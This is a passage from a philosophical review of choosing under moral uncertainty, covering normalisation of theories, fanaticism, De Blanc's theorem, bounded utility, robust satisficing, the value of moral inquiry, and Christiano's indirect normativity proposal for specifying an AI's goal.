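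The remedy is to rescale once, over every option that could ever arise. Lockhart's rule then fails for theories such as total utilitarianism, on which there is no best or worst possible option. Variance can still work for some of these theories, provided that very high and very low scores are rare enough. But nobody can survey every conceivable option, and for this reason among others MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale over the available ones. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that every method of this kind, not only variance, violates at least one of three conditions: respecting unanimous preferences among the theories, preventing one theory from deciding everything, and preventing an irrelevant option from changing the result. According to the post, the search for a principled method has in a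 certain sense failed.

Variance also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the moderate tax and the high tax could each start on any of 100 days, and the date makes no difference on any theory. The minister now has 201 options, and all but one involve a tax. On theories 2 and 3 the two taxes differ by only a few points, so the standard deviations of those theories fall to about 1.61 and 1.18, while theory 1's barely changes. The rescaled averages become 1.00 for A, 3.77 for B and 3.86 for C, so the high tax wins only because each start date was counted as a separate option.

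MacAskill and colleagues reply that the calculation needs a measure, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If no tax, a moderate tax and a high tax each have size 1/3, then each starting date has size 1/300 and B wins as before. The result no longer depends on how finely the minister divides her options, but she still has to choose the sizes. If she gives no tax a size of 1/201, C wins again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there is a principled way to choose a measure over all possible options. Without one, the method replaces an arbitrary choice of units for the theories with an arbitrary choice of sizes for the options.

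### Theories that don't supply numbers

All these methods assume that each theory measures choiceworthiness on a scale, but many theories don't. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid certain acts without ranking them, let alone making one five times as bad as another. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and compares three general approaches to it.

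One approach is to reduce every theory to the form of the least structured one. If the minister gives some credence to a theory that only divides acts into permitted and forbidden, she can treat her other theories the same way, counting only their best options as permitted. All three theories then forbid B, and she loses the information that showed it was a good compromise. The opposite approach adds structure to the simpler theory, for example by scoring permitted acts 1 and forbidden acts 0. That treats all forbidden acts as equally wrong, which people who believe in the commandments would deny.

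Tarsney tentatively defends a third approach, aggregation in several stages, as the least bad. The agent first combines the theories that share a scale, then combines the result with theories that supply less information. MacAskill and colleagues considered a procedure of this kind and rejected it because of the following case. Theory X only ranks the options, while theories Y and Z share a scale.

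| Option | X (credence 4/9) | Y (2/9) | Z (3/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | 20 | 0 |
| B | Second | 10 | 10 |
| C | Worst | 0 | 20 |

Averaging Y and Z gives A, B and C scores of 8, 10 and 12, so their combined ranking puts C first, with a credence of 5/9. C wins when the Borda rule compares this ranking with X's. If the agent then rejects Y, X has a credence of 4/7 and Z has 3/7, so A wins. Rejecting a theory that ranks A highest has changed her choice from C to A.

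MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose a single step instead. They convert X's ranking into Borda points and rescale these to have the same variance as the scores that Y and Z share. One Borda point is then worth 10 on the shared scale, and A wins both before and after the agent gives up Y. But as Tarsney pointed out to them, a similar reversal can happen if Y and Z are one theory applied to two possible states of the world and the agent averages over the states before she rescales. They avoid this by averaging over facts and theories together, but they must then ignore what any theory that rejects expected value implies about risk.

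Theories with incomparable values cause a different problem. Suppose Beth thinks that pleasure and achievement may both be valuable, and is certain that if they are, neither can outweigh the other. She also gives some credence to a theory on which only pleasure matters and to one on which only achievement does. Variance would put these two theories on one scale, which implies an exact amount of pleasure she should give up for an achievement. This seems odd when she believes no such trade-off exists. And if even one theory she takes seriously leaves most options incomparable, the expected choiceworthiness of those options may be undefined.

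### Asking what the agent would want

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) traces three problems with averaging to a single cause. Averaging works only for theories that supply suitable numbers, it requires comparisons between theories, and it allows an improbable theory with enormous numbers to outweigh the others. All three problems arise because the agent takes the value of each option directly from the theories, whereas ordinary decision theory starts from what the agent herself wants.

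His example is a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favors her family. The impartial theory assigns a value of 1,000 to donating to a malaria charity and 10 to helping relatives, while the family theory assigns 40 to donating and 60 to helping relatives. Weighted by her credences, donating averages 424 and helping relatives averages 40, so the higher-scoring option is the one favored by the theory she finds less probable.

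Makins would have her ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, all things considered. Writing d(A | T) for the strength of that desire, she should maximize

ED(A) = Σ P(T) × d(A | T), summed over all theories T.

Suppose that if the impartial theory were true, the strength of her desire would be 100 for the donation and 40 for helping her relatives. If the family theory were true, it would be 40 for the donation and 90 for helping her relatives. The donation then scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, and helping her relatives scores 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70. She still takes account of how much is at stake, but she need not care a hundred times as much because a theory's numbers are a hundred times as large.

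The same question makes sense for theories without numbers. Someone who thinks lying may be absolutely forbidden can imagine that it is and ask how much she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing. People weigh moral considerations against other things in this way whenever they decide whether a flight is worth the pollution. Makins argues that these desires are already on one scale because they all belong to one person.

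The philosopher Richard Bradley denies that we can compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins replies that Bradley describes wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains, which looks like such a comparison. We also compare probabilities across suppositions without difficulty. These examples show that the comparison can be meaningful, but an agent may still find it very hard to say whether her desire to divert a trolley if utilitarianism were true would be stronger than her desire to leave it alone if Kant were right.

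A more serious worry is that strength of desire can depend on things that have nothing to do with morality. MacAskill and colleagues made this objection to Sepielli's earlier proposal, which measured the stakes by how strongly the agent would be disposed to blame someone. The agent might be so depressed by the truth of a demanding theory that she would hardly blame anyone, yet the wrongs would be no smaller. Makins can reply that his rule concerns instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's ends, and doesn't measure moral stakes. A person can be instrumentally rational while caring too little about morality, though Makins accepts that we may criticize her for that on moral grounds.

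This reply limits what the rule can do. MacAskill and colleagues asked how a morally conscientious person should act, and Makins objects that hardly anyone cares only about morality. But some people want to give each moral consideration the weight it deserves. Makins concedes that swamping returns if moral judgments necessarily override all other motives. It can also return for anyone whose desires closely follow the theories. A minister who wants to care about the carbon tax exactly as much as morality requires would still have to find out whether to multiply theory 2's scores by 4.

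## Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Multiplying one theory's scores by 4 changed the minister's choice of carbon tax. If scores have no upper limit, an extremely unlikely possibility can decide what an agent should do. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) compares saving one life for certain with a lottery that will probably do no good but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Suppose the chance is one in a trillion and the prize is 10^15 lives, each worth as much as the one the agent could save. The lottery is then worth 10^−12 × 10^15 = 1,000 lives in expectation, so an agent who maximizes expected total welfare must let the person die. A larger prize can always make up for a smaller chance, because total welfare has no upper limit.

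A moral theory can also introduce a small probability of enormous stakes. Suppose a doctor can save five patients by telling a lie. She is almost sure that the lie would be harmless, but she has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which any lie is as bad as ten million deaths. If her theories measure value on a common scale, the expected harm of lying is equivalent to 10^−6 × 10^7 = 10 deaths, while the lie saves about five lives, so she should tell the truth. A theory that forbids lying absolutely would have even more influence. One way to model such a theory is to let other considerations count only when the options are equally likely to break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent would then have to minimize the probability of breaking it, whatever the other consequences.

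Fanaticism is the thesis that, for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, there is some larger good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure good. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. If the sure good is worth x, a chance p of getting any good worth more than x/p has a higher expected value. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes this as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. But it is hard to find a theory that avoids the result without implying something just as strange.

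### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but it has only about a 2 × 10^−22 chance of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

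A theory can respond in three ways:

- **Recklessness** accepts the final ticket. For any sure payoff and any tiny probability, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity** rejects at least one exchange. At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity** holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

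Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the third response. Someone who gives it thinks each ticket is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last, and so could lose by trading as Ursula did.

Ordinary caution is not enough to make a theory timid. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, a cautious agent can give small chances of good outcomes less weight. If she squares the probabilities, the chance in Wilkinson's lottery counts as 10^−24 rather than 10^−12, but a prize of more than 10^24 lives would still outweigh the life she could save instead.

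### De Blanc's theorem

Wilkinson's lottery has a definite expected value, but De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that an agent who gives some probability to every computable possibility may be unable to assign an expected value to any action available to her.

This is the same difficulty that the function 10^100 × u caused for Oesterheld's formula. A slightly longer program can specify a vastly larger number, so the possible utility can grow much faster than the program's probability shrinks.

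In de Blanc's model, an agent acts, receives a perception, acts again, and so on forever. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the actions so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and an algorithm can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's program. Priors like Solomonoff's meet this condition.
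- Utility is computably unbounded above. This means that an algorithm can recognize some finite sequences of perceptions as guaranteeing at least a certain utility, whatever comes later, and that there is no limit to how much such sequences can guarantee.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. For any number m, a program can find a sequence of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least m. It considers every finite sequence that starts with what the agent has already perceived, and runs the algorithm on all of them side by side until one qualifies.
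2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a standard list prints before stopping. B outgrows every computable function. Otherwise, there would be a computable function f and a constant c such that f(n) + c was always greater than B(n). We could then write a program that works out its own number in the list, m, and prints f(m) + c. By definition B(m) would be at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.
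3. For each j, take the program among the first j that prints B(j), and turn it into an environment. This environment produces everything the agent has perceived so far, followed by perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least B(j), whatever she does.
4. Turning a program into an environment is a mechanical procedure. An algorithm can therefore calculate a number R(j) such that the environment from step 3 has a probability of at least 1/R(j). By step 2, B(j) is at least as large as R(j) for infinitely many values of j. In each of those cases, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1.
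5. The expected utility of any policy is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1. It is either infinite or, if there are also enough negative terms, undefined.

Experience doesn't help the agent, because it can't have lowered the probabilities of these environments, which correctly predicted everything she has seen. If utility is computably unbounded below as well as above, the same argument excludes an infinite positive total, and every policy's expected utility is undefined. She could avoid the problem by considering only programs up to a certain length, since finitely many finite utilities have a finite sum. But she would have to be certain that every longer program was wrong, and the largest utilities among the remaining programs could still dominate her choices.

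### From perceptions to welfare

De Blanc says his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends on perceptions. A welfare criterion depends on the state of the world, and no sequence of perceptions guarantees that anyone is well off, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

But the proof can be adapted to a prior over whole worlds. Suppose some program can turn any number m into a world that fits everything the agent has seen and contains at least m units of welfare. The program might, for example, add enough happy people in a distant region. The rest of the proof then works with worlds in place of environments. The criterion need not be computable, as long as such a program exists. Total utilitarianism probably allows one, although nobody can yet say which physical processes make a person happy. Limiting how well off each person can be does not avoid the result, because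 the number of people has no limit.

The distant people would drop out of the comparison if they existed whatever the agent did, but some programs describe worlds in which they exist only if she gives to charity, and others describe worlds in which they exist only if she doesn't. The difference in expected welfare between giving and not giving then includes infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of −1 or less, so it has no definite value. We could pair the terms so that they cancel, but other pairings would give other totals.

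### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The simplest such rule is to ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. The results depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten years of happy life with a probability of one half. If we count those ten years as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold. But the years could go in millions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a million. If we count these separately, the rule ignores all of them and so makes the offer worthless.

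Beckstead and Thomas repair this with a rule they call tail discounting. The agent arranges each option's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small fixed share of the probability (the threshold) at each end, and compares options by what remains. She considers the ends only to break ties. The comparison no longer depends on how she divides the outcomes, but it still depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of a good enough outcome is still better, although that chance is barely larger than one the rule sets aside. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is also no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

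The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that tail discounting is also open to exploitation. Suppose an agent ignores the best 1 percent of possibilities. She has a ticket that gives her a 1.5 percent chance of $1 million if a coin lands heads. Her overall chance of the prize is 0.75 percent, so she ignores it and pays $1 to exchange the ticket for one that pays $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the original ticket has a 1.5 percent chance of winning, which she can no longer ignore completely, so she gives up her $100 and pays another $1 to get it back. She then has her original ticket and has lost $2. If the coin lands tails, she has lost $1. She could avoid this by foreseeing the second offer and refusing the first, but she would then be keeping a ticket she considers worthless.

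Small risks also add up. Someone who takes a million independent one-in-a-million risks of killing a person has a 63 percent chance of killing at least one. The problem can arise with only two acts, as in a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop them is to shoot them. The agent thinks she may shoot deliberate killers but never people who are unaware of the danger. She accepts a risk of up to 10 percent of breaking this rule, and each skier independently has a 6 percent chance of being unaware. She may then shoot either one, but shooting both carries a risk of 1 − 0.94² = 11.6 percent. If she judges each act separately, she may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one, because a single shot that hits both carries the full 11.6 percent risk.

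### Putting a limit on value

The other standard remedy is to give utility an upper limit. De Blanc's theorem then no longer applies, and if a probability is small enough, no prize can make up for it. A limit is reasonable for money, since hardly anyone would give up $1 million for a 10^−100 chance of an unlimited fortune. It is much less natural for lives, because saving a third person doesn't seem to matter less when you have already saved two.

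A limit also requires extreme caution near the top. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring a person very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles that depend on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

B offers 10^70 times as many happy years, but they add almost nothing to utility, so the extra second of misery can make A the better gamble. Our poor grasp of tiny probabilities can't explain this result, because both outcomes have a probability of one half.

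Beckstead and Thomas also describe a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but can't rule out that someone forged the records. Suppose the utility of n good lives is 1 − 2^(−n/10^9), so that each billion lives closes half of the remaining gap to the limit. If the records are true, there have been 50 billion good lives. There is a one-in-a-million chance that they are forged and there have been none. One policy adds a million good lives if the records are true, and another adds ten if they are forged. The second policy raises expected utility about 11,000 times as much, because a million more lives add almost nothing to the utility of a world that is already so good. So a theory designed to exclude long shots favors a policy with only a one-in-a-million chance of doing any good.

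This kind of objection relies on separability, the principle that things an act doesn't affect should not change how we rank it. Russell (2021) examines the objection and a related argument of Wilkinson's in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. But separability may be too strong. One argument against fanaticism that Kosonen lists in *Expected Value Fanaticism* is that separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, which favors an option that is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Since few people would give up stochastic dominance, opponents of a limit can't appeal to unrestricted separability.

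A higher limit would make extreme caution rarer, but it would also bring back the preference for long shots. If lives keep their full value up to a total of 10^30, Wilkinson's lottery is again worth 1,000 lives. A limit on how low utility can fall would be even harder to accept than an upper limit. In a world that was already terrible enough, further suffering would hardly count, so the agent should risk a vast amount of it for a small chance of relief.

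### Benefits to separate people

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an argument for fanaticism, adapted from Kacper Kowalczyk, that does not assume expected value theory. Suppose we can either give one year of life to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a year and a day. The second option will almost certainly help nobody. But each person has a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting either way, and the benefit is a day longer under the second option. The second option therefore gives everyone a better prospect, so by a principle called ex ante Pareto, it is better overall.

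If choosing the person at random doesn't affect the value of helping her, then giving one particular person an extra year for certain is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of a much larger good. The same reasoning works for a billion people or any other number. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that it matters how the million chances are correlated, even though the correlation doesn't change any individual's prospects. Under the first option exactly one person is certain to benefit, whereas under the second either everyone benefits or nobody does. Someone who wants to be sure of helping somebody will care about that difference and will reject the Pareto principle.

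The argument also does not establish full fanaticism. A view that maximizes expected average welfare, with limits on how well or badly off each person can be, ranks the second option higher even though its values are bounded. Full fanaticism requires a further premise, such as that adding enough good lives can make up for any loss of value and enough bad lives can cancel any gain.

### Gambles better than all their outcomes

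The main formal argument against fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gamble saves 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Its expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. It is therefore better than saving any finite number of lives, although it can only save a finite number.

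Suppose an agent has one such gamble, and someone offers to exchange it for a second, independent one, but one life would be lost in the exchange. She refuses, because the second gamble is no better than the first. But once she learns how many lives her gamble will save, she will want to make the exchange, whatever the number is. She knows this in advance, so she would give something up to avoid finding out.

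Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a similar problem, even if it rejects expected utility. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Consider a gamble with a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, a ⅛ chance of x₃, and so on without end. It is at least as good as the ¼ chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other payoff it could produce. A reckless theory must accept this or deny that an option is at least as good as another whenever its outcome is sure to be at least as good. Theories with bounded utility avoid the problem. Kosonen also lists exploitation among the arguments against fanaticism, so the money pump for tail discounting does not clearly favor fanaticism.

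Reckless agents also care too much about infinity. If a tiny chance of a large finite payoff beats any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and can either build a finite utopia or research ways to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research for as long as any doubt remains. In our own situation the advice might be less strange, because a flourishing civilization has the best chance of achieving infinite value if anyone can. But then the main reason to prevent climate change would be to slightly raise this chance, not to protect people from harm.

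### When an unlikely theory is fanatical

An agent who finds fanaticism unacceptable may still be committed to it unless she is certain that it is false. Beckstead and Thomas show this with Harsanyi's theorem, on which an agent's overall score for an option is a weighted sum of the scores her theories give it. In Hänni and Popper's version, some weights could be zero. Beckstead and Thomas add the condition that she must prefer A to B if at least one theory in which she has credence ranks A above B and none ranks it below. This gives every theory in which she has credence a positive weight. If one of these theories has scores with no upper limit, her overall score has no upper limit either, and her preferences are reckless however small her credence in that theory, unless other theories count the same payoffs as bad and cancel them out.

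The doctor could avoid her problem by denying that one lie and ten million deaths are comparable across theories. That would not help here, because the result holds for any positive weights. Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could treat the result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) finds serious reasons to doubt that approaches from decision theory, such as bounded value or risk aversion, can solve the problem for expected choiceworthiness. Baker also argues that normalizing the theories' scores, for example by variance, fails to solve it.

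Other rules do prevent an improbable theory from taking over. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem mathematically and proposes two of them, the Highest Median and the Highest k-trimmed Mean. For each option, the agent puts the theories' scores in order and weights each score by her credence in the theory. The first rule picks the option with the highest middle score. The second removes a share k of her credence from each end, averages the remaining scores, and picks the option with the highest average. Either rule lets the doctor lie to save her patients, because the extreme score from a theory with a credence of one in a million falls at the end of the order, far from the middle.

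The median discards much information, though. In the minister's original table, the median scores are 0 for no tax, 8 for the moderate tax and 10 for the high tax, so the median favours the high tax despite her credence of 0.45 in a theory that gives it 0. The trimmed mean does better. With k at 10 percent, the scores are about 4.4, 8.1 and 5.6, so the moderate tax scores highest.

But trimming has the same weakness as tail discounting. Suppose a researcher thinks that a painful experiment on animals would be slightly useful, but has a credence of 9 percent in a theory on which it is an atrocity. With k at 10 percent, she ignores that theory completely and goes ahead. If her credence rises to 11 percent, one percentage point remains after trimming, and the theory can again outweigh the others if it assigns large enough stakes to the experiment.

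My Favourite Theory also prevents improbable theories from dominating, but not improbable outcomes. If the agent's favourite theory is total utilitarianism with expected value, she has to choose Wilkinson's lottery.

More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, proposed adjusting the credence in each theory to the situation, separately for each option. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a supply of insulin that many diabetics may need. It can't reliably predict how long the insulin shortage will last, so it gives less weight to evaluations that depend on that prediction. Saving the patient then gets an average score of 2.61, against 2.2 for saving the insulin, so the robot saves the patient even though both of its theories favor the insulin. This violates the principle of respecting unanimous theories, on which Beckstead and Thomas's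 argument relies. Szabo and Modgil leave open whether such adjustments reduce fanaticism. Reducing a theory's weight to a tenth would not be enough, since that theory could still determine the choice if its scores were ten times as large.

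## Deciding by rules, proxies and further inquiry

Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot has to choose a room before it can work out which choice would do more good. People with demanding ethical criteria are usually in the same position. They can follow a rule, go by something easier to estimate, or put off deciding while they try to learn more.

### Rules for repeated use

An agent may have good reason to adopt a rule even if she could evaluate every case separately. Suppose a foundation makes 1,000 small grants a year. A full assessment costs $300 per grant and leads to grants that do an average of $1,000 worth of good each. A checklist costs $10 per grant and leads to grants that do an average of $900 worth. The checklist leads to worse grants, but after evaluation costs its net benefit is $190 higher per grant, or $190,000 a year.

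Simple methods can also be more accurate. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe one called tallying, in which the agent counts the relevant points on which each of two options does better and picks the option with the higher count. Tallying ignores how much each point matters, but a formula that weights the points has to get its weights from past cases. If there are only a few cases, the weights will partly reflect accidents that won't recur.

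Choosing a rule for a whole series of decisions also avoids some of the problems of deciding case by case. For example, the agent who rescaled her two theories separately on Monday and Tuesday did worse by both theories than she would have done with a single plan.

But simple rules tend to be narrow. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, gives the example of the technology company Cisco, which would acquire only companies with 75 or fewer employees, at least 75 percent of them engineers. This rule doesn't help with other decisions, and a company less interested in hiring engineers has no reason to follow it. Thorstad is looking for methods that large institutions can apply to many kinds of problem.

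### Good enough across many futures

One such problem was how high to build the flood wall along the Thames to protect London until 2100. A wall that is too low could lead to a catastrophe, and one that is too high wastes public money, but climate models do not give reliable local forecasts that far ahead. Planners call this *deep uncertainty*. They can list many plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is, and they may have missed others.

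Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed a method for such cases called robust decision-making. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, which went roughly as follows:

1. Build a computer model of how people's decisions about energy affect the economy and the climate.
2. Choose the policies to compare. These were a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together.
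3. Find a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. A search program picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent all the rest.
4. Identify the five quantities that matter most to the decision and vary them to generate scenarios.
5. Calculate each policy's regret in each scenario, which is the gap between its result and that of the best policy.
6. Search the full range for cases in which the favored policy does badly, and revise the analysis if necessary.

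The study found that the combined policy can do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the new technologies get cheaper with scale or people learn about them by adopting them. This finding is useful even without probabilities for those conditions.

The method's developers also recommend a rule for the final choice, called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) explain in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that the agent asks what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that produces such an outcome in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad state the rule more exactly for an agent with a set of probability functions. An option's score is the share of those functions on which its expected value is satisfactory, and the agent may choose any option with the highest score.

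Robust satisficing lets the agent decide what counts as satisfactory, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. In the earlier example, an act saves 100 lives and changes the chance of a million-life outcome by an unknown amount between −0.001 and +0.001, so its expected value lies between −900 and 1,100 lives. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to every amount in that range. If she is satisfied with anything from zero up, doing nothing is satisfactory on every function and the act is satisfactory on only 55 percent of them, so she must do nothing. If she requires at least 50 lives, doing nothing is never satisfactory and the act is still satisfactory on 52.5 percent of the functions, so she must act.

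An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, needs no threshold. It selects the option that has the highest expected value on the largest share of the functions, so here it recommends saving the 100 people. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that it is vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose a combined tax and subsidy is best on 60 percent of the functions and the tax alone on 40 percent. If someone proposes a second combined policy with a slightly larger subsidy, the two combined policies may each be best on 30 percent, and the criterion would then select the tax alone. Under robust satisficing, both combined policies can pass the threshold on the same function, just as a voter can approve more than one candidate under approval voting. This works only if the threshold is low enough for the second-best option to pass.

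Both rules require a way to measure shares of the functions, which looks like assigning probabilities to them. If the shares are probabilities that each function is the correct one, the agent can average over the functions, as Leonard Savage pointed out. In the example, the average change in the chance of the million-life outcome is zero, so the act is worth 100 lives and she is again maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the functions need not be rival candidates for the correct one. Perhaps even an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have only the set of functions, in which case a share of the set is not a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. It also doesn't help when planners count possible futures instead of probability functions, as they usually do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

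### When feedback can test a procedure

Thorstad considers robust decision-making a heuristic, meaning a procedure that people use because it works well enough for them, and not a new account of what makes a decision right. Mogensen and Thorstad had already pointed out that the methods are too recent for anyone to have seen how well they work in the long run. The evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty doesn't favor any particular replacement. If we knew what kinds of procedure lead to good results over such long periods, they add, we would not be so deeply uncertain. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to come mainly from intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

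Thorstad argues that the heuristic suits institutions because they can carry out lengthy analysis, deliberate collectively and have to explain their decisions. Those are good reasons for a planning office to use it, but they do not show that it will lead the office to choose the right height for a wall.

The same difficulty affects anyone who turns to rules because she is clueless about total consequences. Following a rule means performing a long series of acts. If she can't tell which of two acts has better total consequences, she usually can't tell which of two rules does either.

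People can use feedback to test a procedure when results arrive soon, there are many similar cases, and they can measure what they care about without relying on the proxy itself. A health program might use the number of bed nets delivered as a proxy for deaths prevented. Researchers can check this proxy by giving nets to some villages and not others, then counting deaths. But the trial can't show how the nets will affect total welfare over the next thousand years, because nobody will be able to observe that in time. Even a larger trial couldn't show how a year of a child's life compares with a year outside a cage for a thousand hens.

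Even a proxy that has passed its test can fail once people start aiming at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the program pays its staff for each net they deliver, they may take the nets to towns that are easy to reach and have little malaria. The number of nets delivered will then rise without a fall in deaths. The trial measured the effect of nets in villages that researchers chose, so someone has to keep counting deaths after the program adopts the proxy.

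### What moral information is worth

An agent who doubts her moral theories can also try to resolve the doubt before she acts. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which act A is worth 10 and 0.4 in one on which it is worth −10. The only alternative is worth 0 on both, and the theories share a scale. If she does A now, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she could first learn which theory is true, she would do A only if it was worth 10, which would raise the expected choiceworthiness to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. She should therefore be willing to give up any amount of expected choiceworthiness less than 4 to learn which theory is true.

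Moral inquiry rarely ends in certainty. Suppose theory A has a 60 percent probability of being true, and a period of study has only an 80 percent chance of pointing to the true theory. The study will correctly favor A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and wrongly favor it with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

| Chance that the study points to the true theory | Value of studying, then choosing | Gain over acting now |
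|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 | 4 |
| 80 percent | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4 | 2 |
| 60 percent | 0.36 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 2 | 0 |

In the last row, an unfavorable result would leave her evenly divided between the theories. That would not give her a reason to reject A, so the study is worthless to her even though it would change her credences.

Delay can also reduce the value of A. If waiting halved it, learning the truth first would still have an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, compared with 2 for acting at once. If waiting reduced it by more than two-thirds, she should act at once. The scale of the theories also matters. If A were worth −40 under the second theory, she would not do A without further information, and learning the truth would be worth 6 instead of 4.

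Information can help even an agent who has no precise credence. Suppose her credence in the first theory is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Doing A now is worth between −2 and 6, so she can't say whether it is better than the alternative. But learning the truth first is worth between 4 and 8, and it is better than either course at every credence in the range. This assumes that the inquiry has no important side effects. DiGiovanni points out that research also influences the future in unforeseeable ways, so an agent who is clueless about everything else may be clueless about the value of inquiry too.

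When an act takes time, the agent can sometimes start it and stop later if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose she will learn the truth halfway through the period, when A would have produced half its value, good or bad. Committing to A for the whole period is worth 2. Waiting for the truth and then deciding is worth half of 6, or 3. Starting A at once and stopping if it turns out to be wrong is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Trying A is therefore best if it is reversible, and otherwise waiting is best. In practice, waiting can be irreversible too. A donor who spends a year studying population ethics can't go back and save the children who died of malaria that year.

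### A deliberation that nobody can run

Real inquiry ends when people run out of time. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines a goal for an AI system in terms of an inquiry without that limit. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would identify it. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes Christiano's process, which starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and then specifies an environment in which this simulated person can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The goal is to maximize whatever utility function the person settles on.

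Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The blog post compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state although nobody could count them. A theorem gives the number very accurately without counting. *The formal goal is a pointer* responds similarly to the objection that a related proposal is not computable. It argues that an AI doesn't have to run the process that defines its goal, as long as the definition points to the right values and the AI can learn about them in other ways. Leake and Persson set out that proposal mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. These replies show that estimates are possible in principle, but the estimate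 for primes relies on a theory of how they are distributed, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a person would conclude after centuries of thought.

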